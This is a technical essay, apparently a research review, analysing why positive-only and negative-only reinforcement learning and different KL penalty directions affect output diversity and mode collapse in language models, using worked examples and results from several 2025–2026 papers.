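Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by applying the softmax rule to a single sampled token. In their example, the token "7" leads to the right answer, "2" might too, and "6" does not. Rewarding "7" lowers the probabilities of both "2" and "6", while penalising "6" raises the probabilities of both "7" and "2".

They give three reasons why penalties should preserve variety. A penalty barely lowers the probability of a token the model is almost certain of, so grammar and common phrases survive even when they appear in wrong responses. The probability taken from a penalized token goes to the alternatives in proportion to the probability the model already gives them. And once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the updates for that problem stop.

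The first reason applies equally to rewards, because the two updates are mirror images. The second is the same softmax rule that produces the squeezing effect, so it can also concentrate probability on the most likely output. Only the third is a real difference, since positive-only training keeps updating on problems the model already solves every time.

### Two losses with one gradient

Let P be the probability that the model answers a problem correctly. The positive-only loss is −P, and the negative-only loss is the probability of a wrong answer, 1 − P. The two losses differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient for any network and any set of problems.

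In the running example, A is wrong and has probability 0.90, while B and C are right and have probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. Both losses change the logits of A, B and C in proportion to (−0.090, +0.072, +0.018). The two losses have the same gradient at every point, so training with exact gradients would produce identical models, whatever the step size.

Those identical models would both become narrower. Training on P without a KL penalty raises each right answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, so B's lead over C grows. With small steps, B goes from 4 times as likely as C to about 39 times as likely by the time P reaches 0.95. Pushing down wrong answers therefore doesn't inherently preserve variety. The difference Zhu and colleagues measured must come from ways real training departs from the exact gradient.

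One departure is in the loss, where Zhu and colleagues divide each response's contribution by its length, T. The positive-only step then equals the negative-only step plus the gradient of the average of 1/T. This extra term would push positive-only models towards shorter responses even with unlimited samples.

### Sampling noise and early commitment

With a finite number of samples, the two methods are noisy in different ways. Every time the model samples A, negative-only training lowers A and raises B and C by the same small amounts. Positive-only training raises whichever right answer the model samples. With eight responses to a problem, there is a 42% chance that they include B but not C, and an 8% chance of C but not B. For a single sample, the variance of the change in B's log-odds against C is almost 280 times as large under positive-only training as under negative-only training.

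Positive-only and negative-only training differ most clearly once every answer the model gives is correct. Suppose B and C are both correct, and the model gives B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. Negative-only training has no wrong samples to push down, so it leaves the model unchanged. Positive-only training has an average step of zero, but each batch still moves the model towards whichever answer came up more often than its probability predicts. The log-odds of B against C follow a random walk whose steps shrink as the probability of either answer approaches 1, so the model spends longer and longer periods with nearly all its probability on one answer.

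This is an example of a more general effect of baselines. A baseline is a number that a policy-gradient method subtracts from every reward. It doesn't change the expected update, and textbooks usually present it as a way to reduce noise. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a baseline of 0 gives positive-only training and a baseline of 1 gives negative-only training. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that in bandit and reinforcement learning problems, contrary to standard optimisation theory, the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradient do not fully determine how learning proceeds.

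The sign of the updates can matter even when their average and variance are equal. Suppose two equally likely responses have rewards of 1 and 0.7, and training uses one sample at a time with a step size of 1. Every update raises the probability of the sampled response if the baseline is 0, and lowers it if the baseline is 1.7. In both cases, the log-odds of the better response change by +1 or −0.7 with equal probability.

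Suppose the first change is the unlucky one, and the better response falls to 33%. The model then has a 67% chance of drawing the worse response next. With a baseline of 0, drawing the worse response raises its probability again, and the better response falls to 24%. With a baseline of 1.7, drawing the worse response lowers its probability, and the better response recovers to 49%. Mostly positive updates therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model sampled early, while mostly negative updates tend to shift probability back to the alternatives.

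Zhu and colleagues also tested a method between the two extremes. Weighted-REINFORCE multiplies the reward for correct responses by 0.1 and leaves the penalty for incorrect ones at full strength. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as using a baseline of 0.91 with rewards of 0 and 1. On MATH, it scored 76.6% at pass@1, level with PPO, and 96.7% at pass@256. With exact gradients, the update would again have had the same direction as rewarding correct responses alone or penalizing incorrect ones alone, so the result is consistent with the baseline explanation. But changing the weight also changes how clipping and old samples affect training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sampling noise.

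### Old samples, clipping and the weight of each problem

Zhu and colleagues collected responses to 1,024 problems at a time and updated in mini-batches of 256. If both figures count problems, the model changes three times before the last mini-batch. The equality of the two gradients holds only for samples from the current policy, so it starts to fail at the second update.

Clipping, PPO's limit on each response's influence, also begins to matter after the first update. It depends on the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when sampled. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that every ratio is inside the permitted range before the first update, so clipping has no effect on that update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives that a positively rewarded response stops contributing when its ratio rises above an upper limit, and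 a negatively rewarded one stops when its ratio falls below a lower limit.

Zhu and colleagues apply such limits to each token, at 1.2 and 0.8. A correct token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the push, while one at 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. In positive-only training, clipping therefore holds back rare correct tokens the most, which should narrow the model's distribution. In negative-only training, a wrong token at 0.90 can lose 0.18 before the limit applies, but one at 0.01 can lose only 0.002. Both effects would widen the entropy gap between the two methods. The study has no run without clipping, so it does not measure how large these effects are.

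Another possible cause is how much each problem counts. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives that if a share p of the responses is correct, each correct response gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that the total positive and negative weights are equal in size on average for every problem. However, correct and wrong responses emphasise different problems. The correct responses' part of the update multiplies the gradient of the success probability P by 3 when the model is right 10% of the time, and by one third when it is right 90% of the time. For the wrong responses, these factors are swapped. Positive-only training with GRPO's weights would therefore concentrate on hard problems,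 and negative-only training on easy ones.

That cannot explain Zhu and colleagues' result, because they turned off normalisation for both halves. With only one kind of reward, subtracting the mean would have removed the signal.

A large step size amplifies the effect of sampling noise, but it cannot make the two methods differ by itself, because their exact gradients would agree at any step size. To measure how much of the gap comes from noise, a researcher could make one update per batch, leave out the length factor and increase the number of responses per problem. Going from 8 to 128 responses would cut the variance to a sixteenth. If noise is the main cause, the two models' entropies should then move closer.

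### Other models and longer training

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that the benefit of negative-only training was "limited to certain models". They trained for 300 steps on a different set of mathematics problems and compared positive-only and negative-only training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

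| Starting model | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved, but less than DAPO | improved, but less than DAPO |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model guessed answers without working | reward fluctuated and the text became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning got worse | reasoning got worse |

Negative-only training matched DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model on which Zhu and colleagues had their clearest result. They report that negative-only training gets noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE does not.

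The pattern in entropy held up better than the benefit in accuracy. Positive-only training lowered entropy, while negative-only training maintained it. High entropy does not always mean useful variety. Tang and colleagues measure the share of short word sequences in a response that have never appeared before and interpret a high share as discovery, but garbled text would also score well on this measure.

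Positive-only training also made responses shorter, and negative-only training made them longer. Dividing by length would produce this difference, but the losses that Tang and colleagues write down don't include that division, so at least part of the effect must have another cause.

Their training made greater use of old samples, dividing each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 32. They also measured an error that the mathematics leaves out. The software that generates the responses and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Training on negative samples widened this gap, and giving them more weight widened it further. Part of the instability under negative-only training may therefore come from using samples whose distribution differs slightly from the policy's.

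Training on both correct and incorrect responses, with extra weight on the incorrect ones, was more reliable. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the weight on either correct or incorrect responses multiplied by factors from 0.2 to 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute values, and halving the weight on correct responses gave the best validation results. Weighted-REINFORCE also beat DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average over five benchmarks.

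### Pushing down likely and unlikely tokens

How a penalty changes entropy depends on how likely the penalised response is. The next table uses the four responses from the squeezing example and shows how fast entropy changes, per unit of step size, when training pushes one of them down or up in small steps. The figures follow from the softmax rule.

| Response | Probability | Pushed down | Pushed up |
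|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Second | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Third | 0.09 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Of the four responses, only the most likely one raises entropy when it is pushed down. If training penalised the model's samples regardless of quality, the four effects would cancel on average, because the model samples the most likely response most often. Negative-only training therefore broadens this distribution when the most likely response is wrong and narrows it when only less likely responses are wrong.

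Tang and colleagues found the same four-way pattern in a real model. They changed the weight of either the most likely or the least likely 20% of tokens, separately for correct and incorrect responses. Extra weight on likely tokens raised entropy when the responses were incorrect and lowered it when they were correct. Extra weight on unlikely tokens had the opposite effects. This is the most direct evidence that the sign of an update does not by itself determine whether the update narrows the model's output distribution.

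A3PO is a training method based on this finding. It starts by doubling the weight on unlikely tokens in correct responses and likely tokens in incorrect ones, then gradually returns to normal weights. On three mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 53.2%, against 48.3% without either change. Either change alone gave 50.8%, so the two helped equally.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing also limits reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, but their evidence depends on model size. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, GRPO with 3,000 training problems lowered the pass@128 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 40.0% to 36.7% but raised that of the 7B model from 34.7% to 48.0%. They suggest that smaller models start with sharper distributions, which would make squeezing worse. The benchmarks have 150 problems in total, so the smaller model's loss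 amounts to five problems. There was also no negative-only or positive-only run, so we can't tell which half of the signal caused the loss.

The proof lowers only the penalised token's logit, which multiplies every other token's probability by the same factor, so it does not establish squeezing. In the four-response example, lowering the fourth logit by 1 multiplies the other three probabilities by 1.006. Squeezing comes from the rest of the gradient step, which raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely tokens.

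SPS, the proposed remedy, alternates GRPO with short stages in which the model imitates its own less likely responses. Compared with GRPO, it raised average pass@128 by 5 to 9 points on the 1.5B model, but on the 7B model the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. Each imitation stage has only four steps, at a thousandth of the learning rate used for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how these stages could change the model's probabilities much. Huo and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of the models' most likely responses. On AIME 2024, the SPS model's values stayed closer to the untrained model's than the GRPO model's did. On AIME 2025, the paper gives the same value to seven decimal places for SPS, GRPO and a third method, which looks like a copying error.

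### Answers of graded quality

The two gradients are equal only when the reward has just two levels. Suppose three equally likely answers earn 0, 0.5 and 1, and training subtracts the mean of 0.5. Positive-only training raises the best answer and lowers the other two equally, while negative-only training lowers the worst and raises the other two equally. The gradients therefore differ even with exact expectations.

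Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *EAPO*, using Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions. They counted a response as positive if its reward was at least the average reward of the four responses to the same question. They used three measures, and higher is better for all of them. Two compare a response with a reference answer, one by shared wording and the other by a model's estimate of relevance. The third is an AI judge's score.

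| Dataset | Training | Shared wording | Relevance | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urology cases | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Urology cases | Positive-only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 |
| Urology cases | Negative-only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 |
| General medical dialogue | GRPO | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| General medical dialogue | Positive-only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| General medical dialogue | Negative-only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

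Entropy collapsed under positive-only training and grew under negative-only training, as it did in mathematics. Negative-only training gave answers closer to the references, but the judge scored them lower, by 0.24 on the general dialogue. This fits the example with three answers, though the measures conflict too much to show which training produced better medical advice.

On the urology cases, taking the best of eight responses raised the shared-wording score by 0.034 under both kinds of training. If the negative-only model had produced a wider range of good answers, it should have gained more from the extra attempts, so this result does not show that it was more varied in a useful way.

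Zeng and colleagues recommend giving negative samples about five times the weight of positive ones. The two runs with that ratio had the highest shared-wording scores on the urology cases, but negative-only training scored higher than both on the general dialogue. Those two runs also differed by 0.039 in relevance on the general dialogue, despite having the same ratio, so small differences between settings may be noise.

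### What differs from offline DPO

The rejected responses in offline DPO come from a fixed dataset, and another model may have written them. They may contain tokens that the policy being trained would almost never produce, and pushing those down moves probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. In negative-only reinforcement learning, the wrong responses are sampled from the policy being trained, so most of their tokens were likely when sampled. Penalising a likely token moves probability towards the alternatives.

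Training on the policy's own samples also limits the push-down automatically. The policy samples a wrong answer less often as its probability falls, so training penalises it less. If the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the average push on the answer's logit shrinks about 900-fold. In offline DPO, a pair containing that answer stays in the dataset however rare the answer becomes. If the chosen response's probability does not change and β is 0.1, the same fall reduces DPO's weight on the pair by only a third. Offline training can therefore keep pushing down a response long after the policy has stopped producing it, which is when squeezing is strongest.

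Imitation changes in a similar way when a model learns from its own samples. Offline imitation uses a fixed dataset, which keeps the policy near the filtered distribution and preserves the variety in the data. Positive-only reinforcement learning draws each new batch from a policy that earlier batches have already changed, so an answer that happens to gain probability is sampled more often and has more chances to gain again.

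The contrast in likelihood is clearer for tokens than for whole responses. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of less than one in a hundred billion. Huo and colleagues point out that such responses still appear in every batch because there are so many of them. Even a typical sample contains a few unlikely tokens, and in a wrong response these get the largest penalties. Squeezing is therefore weaker with fresh samples than in offline DPO, but it still happens.

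## Does the direction of the KL decide how varied the trained model is?

Papers on preference training often conclude that a model trained with a reverse-KL objective will give only a few kinds of answer. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* repeats the common view that the reverse KL in DPO and reinforcement learning is mode-seeking. Lambert draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same property. In his account, a reverse KL can move one mode towards the target without changing an older one, so reinforcement learning preserves the breadth of the model's existing knowledge.

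*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that how varied a fully trained model is depends mainly on its target. In the paper's simulations, a model with a separate score for every response reproduced both peaks of a two-peaked target with either direction of the KL. A flexible model trained for long enough with the usual penalty is therefore as varied as π*.

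### How varied is the optimal policy?

The normaliser Z cancels when we divide the probabilities of two responses under π*:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

The table applies the formula to B and C, the good responses in the running example, which start at 0.08 and 0.02.

| β | Equal rewards | C's reward higher by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B leads 4 to 1 | B leads 2.4 to 1 |
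| 0.36 | B leads 4 to 1 | about even |
| 0.2 | B leads 4 to 1 | C leads 3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | B leads 4 to 1 | C leads 37 to 1 |
| 0.05 | B leads 4 to 1 | C leads 5,500 to 1 |

The middle column is typical of mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case in a simulation with 100 possible responses. One correct answer was 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy, and the trained policy had the same ratio. Training started from a uniform distribution, so the imbalance came from the target.

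When two answers have different rewards, β determines whether the trained policy favors the one with the higher reward or the one more likely under the reference model. The policy gives them equal probability when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In another simulation, the rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and the reference log-probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the switch should occur at β = 0.132. The trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

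Small penalties allow almost no variety. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³. The probabilities of B and C would stay within 3 to 1 of each other only if C's reward exceeded B's by between 0.0003 and 0.0025. A learned reward model is unlikely to be that accurate, so its errors would largely determine which answer the trained model gives.

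*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but it uses a weaker definition of collapse. It proves that the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. With β = 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.5 in C's favour, however, B's probability is about one in 10²¹, so in practice B would never be sampled.

Minimising a reverse KL can produce either a varied or a narrow optimum, depending on the shape of the reward, as two papers show. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward that favours whatever the reference policy underweights, and the optimum is exactly a mixture with two peaks. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) also starts from a mixture, but its reward falls with the squared distance from a single target point. Suppose the reference has equal peaks at −3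 and 3, each with variance 1, the target point is 3, the reward is minus the squared distance, and β is 2. The peak at −3 then moves to 0 and keeps only about 0.01% of the probability.

### Penalising distance in the other direction

With the forward penalty, KL(π_ref || π), the optimal policy is βπ_ref/(λ − r), which also keeps B four times as likely as C when their rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of the whole objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A mode-covering penalty therefore does not necessarily make the whole objective mode-covering.

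The formula also shows that a forward penalty allows collapse. The constant λ must exceed the highest reward, so a response whose reward is below the highest by some gap has probability at most βπ_ref/gap. If a single response has the highest reward, all the others together have probability at most β divided by the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards, so their share goes to zero as β does.

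The next table shows both optima when A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Forward | 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Reverse | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.026 | 0.974 |
| Forward | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.924 |

At β = 0.1, C is 58 times as likely as B under the forward penalty and 37 times as likely under the reverse one. The forward penalty leaves more probability outside the best answer, but most of it is on A, a poor answer. As β shrinks further, the inferior answers' share falls in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse one.

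The forward penalty also gives weak protection against text that the reference policy almost never writes. Suppose a flawed reward model gives a reward of 2 to a nonsense response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹², while A earns 0 and B and C earn 1. With β = 0.2, the nonsense response gets about one billionth of the probability under the reverse penalty and 89% under the forward one. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports a related problem on mathematics, where replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one often moved probability to irrelevant responses and improved single-attempt accuracy only to a limited extent.

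Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar limit for groups of responses that training tends to reinforce together, which they call strategies. With a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if its reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. The result does not apply to strategies that are equally good. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy under GRPO eventually dropped abruptly, with either penalty or without one.

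### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which makes all sufficiently good responses equally likely under π*. It leaves rewards below a threshold unchanged. Above the threshold, it picks the good response z that the reference policy finds most likely and gives each good response y the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

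In the running example with equal rewards and β = 0.2, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.28. This moves the optimum from (0.057, 0.754, 0.189) to about (0.04, 0.48, 0.48). The objective still minimises a reverse KL, so the extra variety comes entirely from the new target.

Making every good response equally likely has the drawbacks of ignoring quality differences above the threshold and favouring answers with many wordings. If C were an idea with 100 wordings, each with a reference probability of 0.0002, each wording would become as likely as B, making C as a whole 100 times as likely as B.

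In *SAGE*, Lee and colleagues change the same part of the objective by multiplying π_ref by a positive guide function q, which makes the optimum proportional to q · π_ref · exp(r/β). If B and C have equal rewards, a guide value four times as high for C as for B would make them equally likely. In practice, the good responses are not known in advance, so the guide promotes unlikely tokens or points where the model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 under three reinforcement learning algorithms.

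GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B. They compared it with two baselines, GRPO and RLOO, which is another policy-gradient method. The three measures of variety in the table cover wording, meaning and the number of functionally distinct answers.

| Model | Training reward | Wording | Meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
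| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied, so whether it "collapsed" depends on the measure. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25 per model. The forward version of MARA leads RLOO by about two standard errors of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. The reverse version's lead is too small to distinguish from noise.

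### When training collapses further than its optimum

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows a collapse that π* cannot explain. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most MARA runs kept both, often in nearly equal shares.

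The rewards were equal, so the optimum for ordinary training, π*, keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. If the base model answered 2 a fifth of the time, so would π*. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the base model's more likely answer, but some settled on 2, which is also the less likely answer under π*. Sampling noise or the path of training must therefore account for part of the collapse.

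A weak penalty would also be slow to restore an answer that training has made rare. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and training has lowered the second to 0.01. With a separate logit for each answer, β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 1, the penalty raises the second answer's logit by only about 0.00003 per update. π* can therefore include both answers even though the trained model almost always gives the first.

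*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward. Without a KL penalty, and with small exact steps on separate scores, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. When B and C have equal rewards, this is the same growth in B's lead that positive-only and negative-only training produce with exact gradients. The lead reaches 88 to 1 when the model gives a good answer 99% of the time, and about 276 to 1 at 99.9%.

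The paper describes this growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable. For equally good answers, the growth is slower because *a* approaches zero as the model stops making mistakes, and B's lead eventually grows only with the square root of training time. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which would bring the optimum back to 4 to 1. The theorem is therefore most relevant to training with no penalty, or with one too weak to have much effect before training ends.

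The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The paper derives the resulting change in logit i as

r_i − p_i Σr

where Σr is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. This is the forward-KL update q_i − p_i multiplied by Σr, for a target q proportional to reward. The remedy therefore changes the direction of the KL and also replaces the target with one that ignores the reference policy. In the running example that target is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so a gain in variety could come from the new target, the new direction or both.

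The gains are large on HypoSpace, a benchmark where language models must propose different hypotheses that fit the same observations. The benchmark lists every valid hypothesis, so the researchers could measure the percentage that each trained model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with scaled rewards | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

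The method estimates probabilities from how often each outcome appears in a group of samples, so its results depend on the group size. With four samples per group, recovery on causal graphs was 17.6%, barely above GRPO. With 16 samples, it ranged from 33% to 44%, depending on how strict the limit on the correction was.

MARA and the scaled rewards were both tested on molecule design, with the same two reward functions and with REINVENT, an established algorithm, as the baseline. For the first reward function, MARA raised the number of distinct high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but did not improve a broader measure of structural variety. Scaled rewards raised the number of molecules from their own baseline of 5,695 to 7,371.

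For the second reward function, training with scaled rewards found 1,478 molecules and REINVENT found one. The REINVENT baseline looks faulty or badly tuned, because in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs it found its first 100 such molecules after about 1,400 evaluations, well within the 5,000 that the other experiment allowed.

### The case for a forward KL

*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL. Its argument starts from maximizing reward r plus an entropy bonus with weight α, for which the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α). GRPO has no such bonus, so the paper treats it as the limit where α goes to zero and the target contains only the highest-reward response. But a forward KL to that target would also end at that response, so this part of the argument points to the target as the cause rather than the direction of the KL.

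The proposed method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of samples, it sets target shares proportional to exp(r/α) and compares them with the policy's shares. The paper calls this an approximation to a forward KL, but the loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of shares, which the researchers chose for stability.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DMPO |
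|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text, quality | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Optimisation problems with images, quality | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy | 42.5 | 44.5 |

The quality score compares each solution with one from a standard heuristic solver, so it doesn't measure how many different answers the model can give. Because invalid solutions score zero, a model can also score higher by producing valid solutions more often. On the problems with images, DMPO's answers were valid 61.9% of the time and GRPO's 55.7%. Dividing the quality score by the validity rate gives the average score of valid solutions, which was about 0.70 for DMPO and 0.69 for GRPO, so most of the gain there came from more valid solutions. On the text problems, the averages were 0.51 for DMPO and 0.48 for GRPO.

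DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training. The paper interprets this as "structured diversity", but a model that has learned only one good method could equally have low entropy and high scores. Counting the distinct valid solutions the model produces for each problem would distinguish these explanations.

The added loss is also less mode-covering than it looks. DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so that longer responses are not at a disadvantage. Suppose two responses of 400 tokens differ in reward by 0.1 and α is 1. When the shares match their target, the average log-probabilities differ by 0.1, so the log-probabilities of the whole responses differ by 40. The response with the higher reward is then about 10¹⁷ times as likely as the other. The usual reverse-KL objective gives the same ratio when β is 0.0025 and both responses have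 the same probability under the reference model. The paper's claim that perfect matching makes sampling proportional to exp(r/α) therefore does not follow from its definition of the shares.

### Comparing DPO with imitation

These experiments compare reinforcement learning methods with one another or with their starting model. None of them compares the variety of models trained with DPO and Pref-FT on the same pairs, so they don't show how much pushing down rejected responses changes variety. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning raises quality but reduces diversity, but that claim does not cover offline DPO.

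The two methods end at different levels of reward, so a simple count of different outputs would not answer this question. The table shows the chance that two answers to the same prompt differ in the running example, with Bradley-Terry labels. In the middle column, A is a single response, and in the next column it stands for 90 equally likely poor responses with the same total probability. The last column counts only pairs with one B and one C. The figures follow from the end points calculated earlier.

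| Policy | A is one response | A is 90 responses | One B and one C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| Pref-FT | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| DPO, which ends at π* | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.285 |

DPO looks more varied than imitation if the poor answers are all alike, and much less varied if they differ. In both cases, DPO gives B four times as often as C, as Pref-FT does. A model can lose variety just because it has stopped making many different mistakes, and a fair measure of variety should separate that from losing good answers.

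Holding reward or distance from the reference policy equal removes much of this confounding. GX-Chen and colleagues come closest to doing this in the experiment with 1s and 2s, where they plotted reward against the entropy of valid answers for many checkpoints. MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and produced more varied answers. On the creative questions, RLOO and both versions of MARA had training rewards within 0.25 of one another, though the researchers did not design the comparison to match rewards.

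In the running example, the same plot would include both DPO and Pref-FT only at low rewards. Pref-FT stops at an expected reward of 0.14 and a KL of 0.009 from the reference, whereas DPO reaches a reward of 0.94 and a KL of 1.96. Imitating the best of N responses would widen the range of rewards shared with DPO, because a larger N raises the reward at which imitation stops. A researcher could then count the distinct good answers from each method at several matched rewards.
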